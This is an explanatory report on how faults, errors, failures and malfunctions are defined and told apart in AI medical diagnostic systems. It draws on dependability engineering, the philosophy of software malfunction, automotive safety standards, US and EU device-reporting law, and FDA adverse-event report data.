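# Malfunction and Error in AI Diagnostic Systems

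## Medical advice models and the terms fault, error and failure

Medical advice models are computer systems that take in information about a person's health and return a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation. Most current ones use machine learning. Developers fit a large set of numbers, called weights, to past examples, and the finished program applies those weights to each new case. Such a system can give bad advice in two ways. It may run exactly as built and still give a wrong answer, as competent doctors sometimes do. Or a hardware component, such as a memory chip, may malfunction briefly and corrupt an answer that would otherwise have been right. These problems need different remedies, but engineers, doctors and regulators describe them in terms that overlap and sometimes contradict each other.

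### The systems in use

The narrowest systems classify an image or a signal. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* describes one example, the AT-Patch system. A patch on the torso records the heart's electrical activity over a long period, software searches the recording for abnormal rhythms, and a physician reviews the result. A clinical decision aid bears more directly on the choice of treatment. TriVerity, which US regulators authorised in 2025, is a blood test for emergency patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It measures the activity of genes that respond to infection, and its algorithm uses the pattern to estimate whether the cause of the illness is bacterial, viral or non-infectious.

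General language models such as ChatGPT have no single medical task, but many people consult them about health. Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey* cites figures from OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, showing that more than 40 million people in the United States use it daily for health questions and that one user in four asks such a question each week. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* announced that US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that the chatbot could draw on their history when answering.

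The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. In September 2026, Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 and cardiology for 154. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and, as IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) points out, does not claim the list is complete.

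None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI or a language model, according to Mesko. The rules for such devices are still undecided. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one difficulty the paper raises is that their output is non-deterministic, meaning that the same question can get different answers. This makes malfunctions harder to identify. If a rhythm classifier gives two different results for the same recording, something is probably wrong, but a chatbot that is working properly may well word its advice differently each time and occasionally change its substance.

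### How well a sound system performs

Three measures describe how good the answers are. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system gives each person in a group an 80% chance of having the disease, about 80% of them have it.

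In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately conventional sepsis model to test a monitoring scheme. Its first version reached a sensitivity of 0.723 and a specificity of 0.933 on 4,067 patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would flag about 72 of them, miss 28, and raise false alarms for about 60 of the other 900. It would therefore give about 88 wrong answers per 1,000 patients even with no fault in its hardware or code.

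An accurate device may also fail to benefit patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and the published literature for the devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025, and found evaluations of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission for only three. For most devices, sensitivity and specificity are close to the best evidence available, and they measure how a system performs when it is working properly.

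### From fault to failure

The terms fault, error and failure come from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with computers whose service people can justifiably trust. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) tried to set out a minimum consensus on the field's terms. A system's service is its behaviour as its user perceives it. The user receives the service at the service interface, which for an advice system is the screen or message that carries the answer. A *failure* is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, at which point it becomes active.

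A server that runs a chest X-ray classifier might have a manufacturing defect in one memory cell, which makes the cell return a 1 when the program stored a 0, but only if the neighbouring cells hold a certain pattern of ones and zeros. This fault can lie dormant for weeks because the cell holds no data that the program needs or the pattern never arises. If the server then reloads the model and stores one of the weights in the bad cell while the pattern is present, the fault becomes active and the processor receives a wrong weight. The wrong weight is the error, which Avižienis and colleagues would call latent as long as no check detects it.

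The error then spreads through the calculation, which engineers call propagation. The processor multiplies the wrong weight by a value from the image, adds the product to a sum and passes the sum to the next layer of the network, where it makes other values wrong. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the X-ray shows a collapsed lung, that the model would normally score it at 0.81, and that any score above 0.50 sends an alert to the radiologist. If the wrong weight changes the score to 0.80, the alert still goes out. If it changes the score to 0.31, no alert goes out, and the screen shows "no finding" just as it would if that result were correct. The server has then failed, because the wrong result has reached the interface.

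Whether the harmless-looking score of 0.80 counts as a failure depends partly on where the interface lies. A radiologist who sees only alerts has received correct service, but for one who sees the score, which is off by 0.01, somebody has to judge whether the difference is a departure from correct service.

Many errors never reach the interface. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error does depends on the system's structure and behaviour. The structure may contain redundancy, which designers may have added for protection or which may have arisen unplanned; they remark that a system without any redundancy is hard if not impossible to build. The program may also overwrite the wrong value before using it, or never use it at all. When an error disappears in any of these ways before it affects the output, this is called masking.

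When the server does fail, the chain starts again one level up. The hospital's worklist, which sorts X-rays by urgency, depends on the server, so the server's failure is an external fault for the worklist. The patient's image drops down the queue, which is an error in the worklist's state. The hospital's service to the patient stays correct if a radiologist still reaches the image within minutes, but the hospital fails the patient if the image waits until evening. The same event is therefore a failure of the server and a fault for the hospital, and the statement "the AI failed" is incomplete unless it is clear which system is meant.

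The defective cell is only one possible starting point. Radiation can also flip a bit in a working cell, and some software bugs appear just as rarely.

### What each profession means by "error"

The sentence "the system corrected the error" can mean different things to an engineer and a doctor. To an engineer, it may mean that a memory circuit restored a flipped bit before any program read it, so nobody outside the machine was affected. To a doctor, an error is a wrong diagnosis, and correcting it means that somebody changed the diagnosis, perhaps after treatment had begun. Machine-learning researchers use the word much as doctors do, since their "error rate" is the share of wrong answers. People disagree about whether correct service means the true diagnosis or the output that the design prescribes, and the answer determines whether the sepsis model's 88 wrong answers involve any error in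 the engineer's sense.

Engineers do not agree on these terms either. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which defines an error as an erroneous state or a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault as the manifestation of an error in software. Under these definitions, a programmer's mistake is an error and the resulting bug is a fault, so the error comes first. Avižienis and colleagues use the reverse order. Khlaaf concedes that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards and domains.

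No terminology will suit everyone. The safest course is to avoid using "error" on its own and to say specifically what is meant. The terms defined below keep the same meanings for the rest of the report.

| Term | Meaning | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | An output that does not match the patient's true condition or the right advice, whatever its cause | "No finding" for a patient with a collapsed lung |
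| Fault | The established or supposed cause of an incorrect state in the system | The defective memory cell |
| Internal error | The incorrect part of the system's state that a fault produces; it may or may not reach the output | The wrong weight and the wrong sums that follow from it |
| Failure | The event in which the delivered service departs from correct service | The alert does not go out |
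| Malfunction | A failure that occurs because the running system has departed from its intended operation | The alert does not go out because of the bad cell |
| Performance limitation | A limit of what the system can do even when every part works as intended | A sound server misses a collapse too slight for its model to pick out |

"Malfunction" has a narrower meaning in this report than in some other sources. Avižienis and colleagues mention it in passing as one of several words for a failure, and device law has its own definition.

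### Reliability, safety and failure on demand

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment. A system can have either without the other. An X-ray server that crashes every afternoon is unreliable, but it does little harm if the radiologists notice at once and read the images unaided. A chatbot could run without interruption, as designed, and still tell a man having a heart attack to lie down and rest. Khlaaf criticizes AI developers' habit of treating a system as safe once it does what they intended, because safety engineering counts harm in full even when the system meets its specification.

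Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. For an advice system, the *probability of failure on demand* is more useful. This is the probability that the system fails when someone uses it, or P(failure | demand). It suits equipment that is mostly idle, such as an emergency shutdown system, because the idle hours matter much less than whether the equipment works when needed. It suits medical advice for a similar reason: a patient who asks a question wants to know how far to trust this answer, and has little interest in how long the system ran without trouble beforehand.

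A little arithmetic shows what the time-based figure leaves out. Let T be the mean time between failures in hours, r the number of questions per hour, and m the average number of answers that one failure spoils. The probability that a given question meets a failure is then about

p = m / (r × T).

Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions an hour and fails once in 1,000 hours on average. If each failure is a momentary fault that spoils a single answer, the probability p that a given answer is spoiled is 1 in 10 million. If each failure lasts an hour and spoils every answer in that time, p is 1 in 1,000. The mean time between failures is the same in both cases, but the risk to the patient differs by a factor of 10,000.

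Khlaaf explains that mean time between failures applies to hardware whose parts break at random and at rates that engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. A model that cannot recognise a rare rash will miss it whenever a patient has that rash, however long the server has been running. Its failure rate therefore depends on the mix of patients and has little to do with running time.

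Measuring failures per question also has weaknesses. The rate depends on the mix of questions, so a figure from healthy people at a screening clinic does not carry over to an emergency department. In a long conversation with a chatbot, it is unclear what counts as one demand, since an early mistake can affect all the later replies. Failures per hour is the more natural unit for a bedside monitor that runs continuously.

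Anyone reporting the figure also needs to say which failures it includes. If every wrong answer counts, the sepsis model fails on about 9% of demands under the assumptions above. A figure for malfunctions alone could be many orders of magnitude smaller, and small probabilities take many tests to establish. When n independent test questions pass without a malfunction, the 95% upper limit on the probability of malfunction is roughly 3/n, so a claim of 1 in 10 million needs about 30 million clean tests and a way to recognise a malfunction if one occurs.

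### Four ways to deal with faults

Avižienis and colleagues sort the remedies into four groups. Fault prevention keeps faults from arising, for example through design rules for chips or programming languages that exclude certain kinds of bug. Fault tolerance avoids failures even when faults are present, as when a second computation of the same X-ray exposes the wrong score before the result goes out. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults, and includes ordinary repairs such as finding and replacing the bad memory module. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults a system contains now, how many to expect later and what they are likely to do. Any reliable figure for failure on demand has to come from this forecasting.

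## Being sometimes wrong and malfunctioning

Counting malfunctions requires distinguishing them from ordinary wrong answers, but the two can look the same from the outside. Suppose two programs search for tumours in CT scans, which are stacks of cross-sectional images, or slices. Detector A reads every slice but never recognises one faint kind of tumour, which accounts for a tenth of all tumours. Detector B recognises every kind, but in one run out of ten, at random, it loses a slice before the analysis starts. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each tumour shows on only one slice, that whenever B loses a slice, it is that one, and that neither program raises false alarms.

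Both detectors have a sensitivity of 90%. Someone who ran each once on the same 1,000 tumours could not tell them apart by the number detected, but could by other comparisons.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours missed in one run, out of 1,000 | 100 | about 100 |
| Tumours missed in both of two runs | 100 | about 10 |
| Chance of a miss for a patient with the faint kind | 100% | 10% |
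| Chance of a miss for a patient with any other kind | 0% | 10% |
| Tumours missed in one run if the faint kind makes up 30% of cases | 300 | about 100 |

If a hospital ran every scan through B twice and acted on an alert from either run, it would find nine-tenths of the tumours that B missed the first time. Running A twice would add computing costs without finding more tumours, because A would miss the same ones again. A's developers would have to train it on more faint tumours or warn hospitals not to rely on it for them. B's developers would have to find out why the slice goes missing.

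Suppose the hospital's contract requires a sensitivity of at least 90%. B meets this requirement even though something in it goes wrong in one run out of ten, and it will pass the acceptance test as often as A does. It seems natural to say that B, unlike A, sometimes malfunctions. If that is right, the difference cannot be how often they are wrong.

### What one wrong answer shows

Suppose that a radiologist finds a tumour that one of these detectors has missed, and does not know which detector the hospital uses. A simple argument suggests that the miss alone cannot show a malfunction:

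1. Correct service for a statistical system is defined over many cases. The developers promise a rate, such as 90% sensitivity.
2. A system can keep that promise and still give a wrong answer in a particular case.
3. A malfunction is a kind of failure, and a failure is a departure from correct service.
4. So one wrong answer does not show that the system has malfunctioned.

Developers promise accuracy rates because nobody can write down the right answer for every possible scan, which is largely why they use machine learning. A hospital whose contract requires 90% accuracy expects the system to miss some tumours.

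The conclusion concerns only evidence. A malfunction may still have occurred, and every miss by B is caused by one. How strongly a wrong answer indicates a malfunction depends on what else could have caused it. The sepsis model that Afdideh and colleagues built gives about 88 wrong answers per 1,000 patients when it is running properly. If momentary faults also spoiled one answer in 10 million, only about one wrong answer in 880,000 would come from a fault. A doctor who blamed the hardware for a wrong answer from that model would almost never be right, even though blaming a lost slice for a miss by B would always be correct.

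The argument is weakest in claiming that a rate defines correct service. The 90% could instead limit how much incorrect service the hospital will tolerate. If an airline promises that 90% of its flights will be on time, the others are still late. Avižienis and colleagues take this view. They say a specification sets the acceptable frequency and severity of service failures, and they call it a dependability failure when a system's service failures are more frequent or more severe than the specification allows. Every missed tumour can then be a service failure, but neither detector has a dependability failure as long as it misses no more than 10% of tumours.

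I think this reading is more natural for medicine, because each patient receives one answer and does not benefit from the other 999 answers. It undermines the argument as stated, but a weaker conclusion still holds. A missed tumour may well be a failure, but whether it is also a malfunction depends on whether the running system departed from its intended operation, which we cannot tell from the miss.

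A single case can still show a malfunction if one checks something other than the answer. Specifications normally contain requirements that apply to every run, such as "analyse all the slices". If a program receives 300 slices and analyses only 299, it has broken that requirement, whether or not the patient has a tumour. Counting the slices analysed in one such run would show that B was malfunctioning, even if tallying a thousand of its answers once each as correct or incorrect would not.

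### The patient given an 80% chance

Many medical programs report a probability, which often makes it unclear whether an answer was wrong. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease the patient turns out not to have. They say nobody can determine whether the device malfunctioned for an individual patient, because an 80% chance of having the disease implies a 20% chance of not having it.

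Babic and colleagues then imagine 100 patients, all of whom the device gives an 80% chance, although only 30 have the disease. Some simple statistics show how far this is from bad luck. If the predictions were right and the patients independent of one another, the expected number of ill patients would be

100 × 0.8 = 80,

with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4.

About 95% of such groups would contain between 72 and 88 ill patients. Thirty is 12.5 standard deviations below the expected 80, and the probability of a result that low is less than one in a trillion trillion. If patients had infected each other, their illnesses would not be independent and the number of ill patients would vary more, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of 50.

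Babic and colleagues suggest that in such a case one might say the device is malfunctioning, since it appears miscalibrated. But the 30 ill patients are not enough to establish a malfunction, because they show that the stated probabilities are badly wrong for this group but not why. The developers may have trained the program at a specialist clinic where 80% of such patients were ill, and a general hospital may then have bought it. Babic and colleagues describe two changes of this sort. In covariate shift, the mix of patient characteristics changes, and in concept drift, the relationship between those characteristics and the disease changes. In either case the program may be running exactly as its developers built it. Alternatively, a software bug may have frozen the output at 0.80 for every patient, whatever the data. Checking calibration cannot distinguish these explanations, but entering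 the record of an obviously healthy patient might, because a frozen output would stay at 0.80.

Good calibration does not rule out a malfunction either. Suppose A and B each examine 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a tumour. Each flags 90 people and clears 910, and about 10 of those it clears have a tumour. If both programs attach the note "1.1% chance of a tumour" to every clear result, both are well calibrated. B is well calibrated despite losing slices because the 1.1% already includes the tumours it misses as a result.

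Babic and colleagues also want regulators to track algorithmic stability, which comes closer to capturing the difference between the detectors. A device is stable if it gives similar outputs for patients who are similar in medically relevant ways. Their example of a failure is a skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raises more false alarms for paler patients. Finding such a problem requires comparing outputs for at least two patients or, in the most extreme case, for the same patient's scan run twice. Detector A would always pass this last test because it misses the faint kind every time, while B would fail within a few runs.

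### Failure measured against function

Avižienis and colleagues define failure by a system's intended function, not by its written specification. They accept that a service may comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users. In that case the specification contains a fault, such as an omission or an unwarranted assumption.

Babic and colleagues give a fitting example, although they use it to make a point about human error. A program for predicting diabetes reports its result as log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. An 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, would appear on the screen as 1.39. Most people cannot turn that number back into a probability, so doctors might often misjudge the risk even though the algorithm is working. The program has succeeded if its function is to compute log odds, but it has failed if its function is to tell doctors how likely diabetes is.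 In the second case, the fault lies with whoever specified the output.

By the same reasoning, A's misses can count as failures. The contract set a figure of 90% but did not specify which tumours the detector could miss. If the faint kind turns out to be an aggressive cancer, the hospital may insist that it never meant to accept a program that could not detect it. It may realise this only after a patient has died. Avižienis and colleagues write that people may recognise a failure only after it has happened, for instance through its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

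In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the cause of A's misses is a development fault, meaning one that arises while people are building a system. Development faults include both mistakes and bad decisions. If A's developers left faint tumours out of the training images by oversight, they made a mistake. If they knew about the gap but thought that more images would cost too much, they made what the scheme calls a deliberate, non-malicious fault. Such faults usually come from trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. These categories fit a trained model well, though applying them takes some interpretation, since a gap in the training data is neither a defective chip nor a bad line of code. The gap leaves a dormant fault in the weights, which becomes active when a scan with a faint tumour arrives.

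On this account, each detector misses a tumour because of a fault, but the faults have different triggers. A's is the patient's scan, which will be the same tomorrow, while B's is a temporary condition in the running machine that will probably have gone by the next run.

The danger of this position is that a determined critic can always blame a wrong answer on the training, since a fault may be merely supposed. Then no system could ever be wrong while working properly. There has to be a limit, and a reasonable one is the point where the input lacks the information needed for a correct answer. If a tumour leaves no trace in a CT scan, better training would not help, and the detector has no defect to remove. People can investigate whether A has reached that limit. If an experienced radiologist or a rival program can find the faint kind of tumour in the same scans, A has a defect, but if nobody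 can, its blind spot is a performance limitation.

### The split in the car standards

Car makers have the same problem with cameras that look for pedestrians, and they use two separate international standards to address it. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, meaning failures or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. An example is a loose connector that blanks the camera's picture. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has broken. These come from a "functional insufficiency", a gap in the specification or a limit on performance that becomes dangerous under a "triggering condition". For example, a working camera may be unable to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun, which is the triggering condition.

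Neither standard governs medical devices, but their terms fit both detectors. B's lost slice is malfunctioning behaviour, and A's blind spot is a functional insufficiency with faint tumours as its triggering condition. Under the standards, engineers would trace the cause of B's lost slice and add a check for missing slices. For A, they would search for conditions under which the detector gives dangerous answers without malfunctioning, including conditions that nobody has thought of yet. Faint tumours remain one of those unknown conditions until somebody sorts the missed tumours by kind. A manufacturer that looked only for malfunctions would find none in A and miss the blind spot.

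The boundary between the standards can shift because it depends on the design intent, which depends on what the designers wrote down. If they wrote that A should find every tumour above 5 mm, and A misses faint tumours larger than that, the misses depart from the intent and start to look like malfunctioning behaviour. The same misses would be a functional insufficiency if the designers had instead written that A should find the kinds of tumour in its training set. The boundary does not separate hardware from software, since ISO 26262 also covers systematic failures such as those from software bugs.

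B could also be classed as sometimes wrong rather than malfunctioning. Suppose its designers had decided that it should discard a slice whenever memory ran short, to keep the queue of scans moving, and that this happened in one run out of ten. The program would then be doing what they intended, but patients would be no better off, and a rerun would help just as much as before. For someone deciding whether to repeat a scan's analysis, whether a wrong answer will recur matters more than which standard covers it.

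### Wrong answers as random failures

Aviation engineers set numerical limits on how often hardware may fail. They do not do this for conventional software, and rely instead on a strict development process to find and correct mistakes. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, proposes a way to give a numerical limit to a trained model. His example is a system that warns pilots when an aircraft on the ground approaches a "No Entry" sign. Every incorrect response counts as a failure, and the probability of failure is

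P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × P(x).

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that x occurs, and 1(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Under this formula, a program can have a failure probability even if it always gives the same answer to the same input, because the only chance involved is in which input comes next. If detector A's inputs are patients with tumours, 1(x) is 1 for every faint tumour and 0 for every other kind, so the sum is 0.10. Pai also proves that, for a classifier with two possible answers, the engineer's failure probability equals what machine-learning researchers call the generalisation error, the expected share of wrong answers on new cases.

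He then models the wrong answers as if they were random hardware failures. The sign detector processes 12 consecutive images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least 6 of them. Under the safety analysis, it may miss a sign in no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. If the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing the sign in each image, the probability of seven or more misses is about 5 in 100,000, which is well within the limit.

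A model's wrong answers tend to recur on similar inputs, and consecutive images of the same sign are very similar. At the other extreme, suppose one sign in ten is so faded that the model misses it in all 12 images, while it always finds the other nine. The miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system now misses one sign in ten, which is 2,000 times the figure from the random model and 500 times the permitted maximum. Real signs probably fall between these extremes, because a sign grows larger in the picture as the aircraft approaches.

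Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption fails because the model's responses are systematic. He says he uses the random model only to set the requirements, and that whoever verifies the finished system must test it on realistic, correlated images. This is a fair answer as long as the tests cover whole signs as well as single images, as his requirements do. If engineers tested only single images, a detector that missed every image of one sign in ten could pass.

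Pai calculates that estimating even the rate per image to within 0.012, with the confidence he asks for, requires at least 26,393 independent images. Frames from a few minutes of video would not count as independent, since most of them are near copies of each other.

The random model predicts the right number of missed tumours for both detectors, but it predicts the effect of repeated runs correctly only for B. Each run of B has an independent 10% chance of missing a given tumour. An engineer who applied the same model to A would expect a second run to find 90 of the 100 tumours A missed the first time, but it would find none of them. Pai's terms do not distinguish the two cases, because he calls a missed sign a malfunction of the trained component. He does note that this event represents insufficient performance and that failure analyses usually count only hardware failures.

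### Whether software can malfunction at all

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) reject the natural verdict on B from the opposite direction. *On malfunctioning software* argues that software, strictly speaking, cannot malfunction and can only be badly designed. It distinguishes a type, such as a particular model of dart gun, from its tokens, the individual guns. A token *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of its type miss just as often. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is dysfunctional, because it sometimes fails to start the engine when a normal motor would.

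They then apply this definition to software. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so if one does worse than the others, the hardware is to blame. If every copy does badly, nothing has gone wrong with any particular copy, and the designer is to blame. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies *x* by *y* but writes one that adds them. In their view the program does not malfunction, because it adds correctly and every copy adds equally well.

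One objection is that the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, may introduce a mistake even when the program and the hardware are both fine. Floridi and colleagues reply that the compiler is also software, so the same argument applies, and the mistake is a design error in the compiler. Dewhurst (2020) argues similarly in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that there are only hardware problems and programming errors, and that neither is a distinct kind of computational malfunction.

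Detector A is like the cheap dart gun, because every copy of A misses faint tumours. Detector B is like the starter motor only if the cause of its failures is confined to one machine. If the cause is a bad memory module in one hospital's server, that server dysfunctions, because other servers running the same program do better. If the cause is a bug in the program, every hospital's copy of B loses a slice in one run out of ten. No copy is then worse than the rest, and B is badly designed, as A may be.

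That result is consistent, and it usefully indicates who has to act. The hospital replaces a memory module, whereas the manufacturer has to correct every copy. But it puts a B with a software bug in the same class as A, although a second run would find most of the tumours B missed but none of those A missed. The argument also depends heavily on comparing copies. An engineer would say that the buggy program malfunctions whenever it drops a slice, since it was supposed to read them all, and would not need to know how other copies behave. This seems the better use of "malfunction" when the question is what happened to one patient's scan.

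Floridi and colleagues also describe a second kind of malfunction, misfunction, in which an artefact does its job but has an undesirable side effect that it could have avoided. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions because other ovens do not scorch floors, but a petrol car that pollutes does not misfunction as long as no comparable car can run without polluting. They accept that a type of software can misfunction in this sense, although they doubt that this is a genuine malfunction. The idea does not strictly apply to A, because missing a tumour is a lack of the intended effect, not a side effect. But the standard can change as technology improves, and Floridi and colleagues expect that people may come to regard pollution as a misfunction once clean cars are widely available. Similarly, people could regard A's blind spot as a limit of the technology this year and as a design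 error next year, once a competitor can detect the faint kind of tumour.

*Can't Software Malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025) gives the most direct reply to the case against software malfunction. It argues that this case assumes that software engineers have complete control over what a machine does and that software is a self-contained unit. According to the paper, neither assumption fits current practice, because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and many people and other programs are involved in creating and running it. A digital product may therefore behave badly without a hardware failure or a design error.

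B's lost slice could easily be such a case. Suppose that the scanner's manufacturer releases an update that sends slices slightly faster, that the hospital's network sometimes delivers them out of order, and that B stops waiting for a late slice after two seconds. Each part may meet its own specification, and a slice still disappears in one run out of ten. The loss would be a design error if somebody should have foreseen this combination, but it would be hard to say who. De Haas and Houkes hold that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

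### Design errors in a trained model

After this criticism, Primiero returned to the subject with two other philosophers in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025). They agree with the criticism of the two assumptions, but object that de Haas and Houkes merely move the blame from some software engineers to others. Their example is a 2008 update to the game EVE Online that used the same file name as a Windows start-up file and left thousands of computers unable to start. Floridi and colleagues had traced this to a design error by the game's developers. According to Buda and colleagues, de Haas and Houkes instead blame Windows engineers for letting a program delete such a file.

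They also point out that a trained model does not fit the older theory, because its function emerges from the training data and nobody writes it down in advance. They therefore treat the model as part of a larger system that includes the training data and the training program, and they count any error in either as a design error of the whole system. On this view, if A's training images contained too few faint tumours, the detector clearly has a design error, even if every line of its code is correct.

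Buda and colleagues do not conclude that every wrong output comes from such an error. They describe a face recognition system that classifies people by gendered facial traits and labels a man with feminine features as female. The system performs its intended function but is still wrong about the man. They also mention the Rashomon effect, in which several models trained on the same data perform equally well in tests but contradict each other about individual cases. Two hospitals could buy tumour detectors with the same 90% sensitivity but different blind spots, and whether a patient's tumour was found would depend on the hospital. It would be odd to say that a detector malfunctions whenever it misses a tumour that the other would find.

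Users' needs might settle what counts as correct if the designer's intention cannot. In the doctoral thesis *Bias and Miscomputation*, Manganini (2025) proposes that a machine-learning system is correct to the extent that it meets the requirements its users converge on in a given setting. One hospital might use A as a second opinion after a radiologist has read the scan, and another might use it to decide who can go home without seeing a radiologist. On this view, the same program could be correct in the first hospital and incorrect in the second. This suits medicine, where the harm from a missed tumour depends on what people do with the result. The view is less helpful when users disagree. A patient may want a detector that misses nothing, while the clinic's manager wants one that doesn't lead to too many follow-up scans, so there may be no agreed standard for judging A. They would agree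 much more easily about B, since neither wants it to leave out part of a scan.

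## Malfunction in device law and adverse-event reports

A manufacturer that learns that its diagnostic system missed a tumour has a few weeks to decide whether the law requires it to tell the regulator. In the United States, that decision depends partly on the legal definition of malfunction, which is much wider than the engineering idea of a running system that departs from its intended operation.

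### The US definition

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as the "failure of a device to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim in the device's labelling, and the intended performance is the use for which the maker labels or markets the device. The definition does not specify a cause, so a flipped bit, a software bug and a gap in the training data can all produce a malfunction in this sense.

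Suppose detector A, which never recognises one faint kind of tumour, is labelled as having a sensitivity of 90%. At a hospital where the faint kind makes up 30% of tumours instead of 10%, A falls short of that figure, so it arguably malfunctions in law even though it runs exactly as its developers built it. The manufacturer could reply that the 90% applied only to patients like those in its own tests, and whether A malfunctioned would then depend on the wording of the label. Detector B, which loses a slice of the scan in one run out of ten, malfunctions in law if its specifications require it to read the whole scan, even at a hospital where its sensitivity meets the 90%.

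Manufacturers have to report a malfunction only when information reasonably suggests that it occurred and that, if it happened again in the same device or a similar one, it would probably cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. This duty applies even if no patient was harmed. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

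A manufacturer must also report when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if the device did not malfunction. The Code of Federal Regulations lists inadequate design, labelling and user error among the possible contributing factors. If A misses an aggressive cancer and the patient dies, its manufacturer may have to report the death to the FDA even if A met every specification. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions alone, and doctors' offices fall outside the rule. A manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

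Medical researchers often count errors rather than malfunctions. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the plan for a review of clinical trials, defines an AI error as any inaccurate output. By that definition, all 88 wrong answers per 1,000 patients from the sepsis model described earlier would be errors, but they would not necessarily be malfunctions under US law if the label states the model's true accuracy.

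### European law and the software standards

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses the broader term "incident", which covers any "malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device on the market, as well as use errors due to ergonomic features, inadequate information from the manufacturer and undesirable side effects. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, meaning those that directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The word "indirectly" matters for diagnostic software, which usually harms patients through the treatment they then receive or miss.

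The US definition has no counterpart to "deterioration." A separate article of the EU regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not individually serious, if the increase could affect the balance of benefit and risk. European law therefore provides a way, at least on paper, to report a slow decline in a device's performance.

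ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, covers how manufacturers assess possible failures before a device reaches the market. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Manufacturers must look for hazards in both normal and fault conditions, so they have to consider a blind spot in a system that is working normally as well as a fault that loses an image slice. If they cannot estimate the probability of harm, they must list the possible consequences and base their decisions on those.

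IEC 62304 covers the development of medical software. As amended in 2015, it requires manufacturers to assume that the probability of a software failure is 1 when they classify software by safety. This is a planning assumption, made because engineers have no agreed method for estimating how often a program will fail. Software falls into class C, which requires the most thorough development, if its failure could lead to death or serious injury even after the manufacturer has taken account of safeguards outside the software. For a program that analyzes chest X-rays, the manufacturer would assume that it will at some point show "no finding" for a collapsed lung. A radiologist who promptly reads every image might count as an outside safeguard and lower the class. The manufacturer could not lower it by claiming that the program fails only once in 10 million images.

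The manufacturer of a trained model can measure how often the working model gives wrong answers and enter that figure in its risk analysis, but it enters no measured probability for bugs and other software failures. So anyone who wants to know how often such devices malfunction has to look at what happens after they go on sale.

### What the reports contain

The FDA collects reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Between January 2015 and October 2021, it received at least 266 reports about 25 devices that use machine learning. Of these, 238 were coded as malfunction, 25 as injury and one as death. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) notes that 16% of the reports described actual harm and 4% near misses.

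Researchers who read the 266 reports traced 218 of them (82%) to problems with the data going into the device. In 203 of those, the equipment captured no data at all, because a scan stopped halfway, a part broke or an X-ray arm moved without a command. A single mammography system accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 28 reports (11%) concerned a problem inside the device, and in 25 of these the main problem was an incorrect result, such as a wrong heart rate or an insulin dose that was too high.

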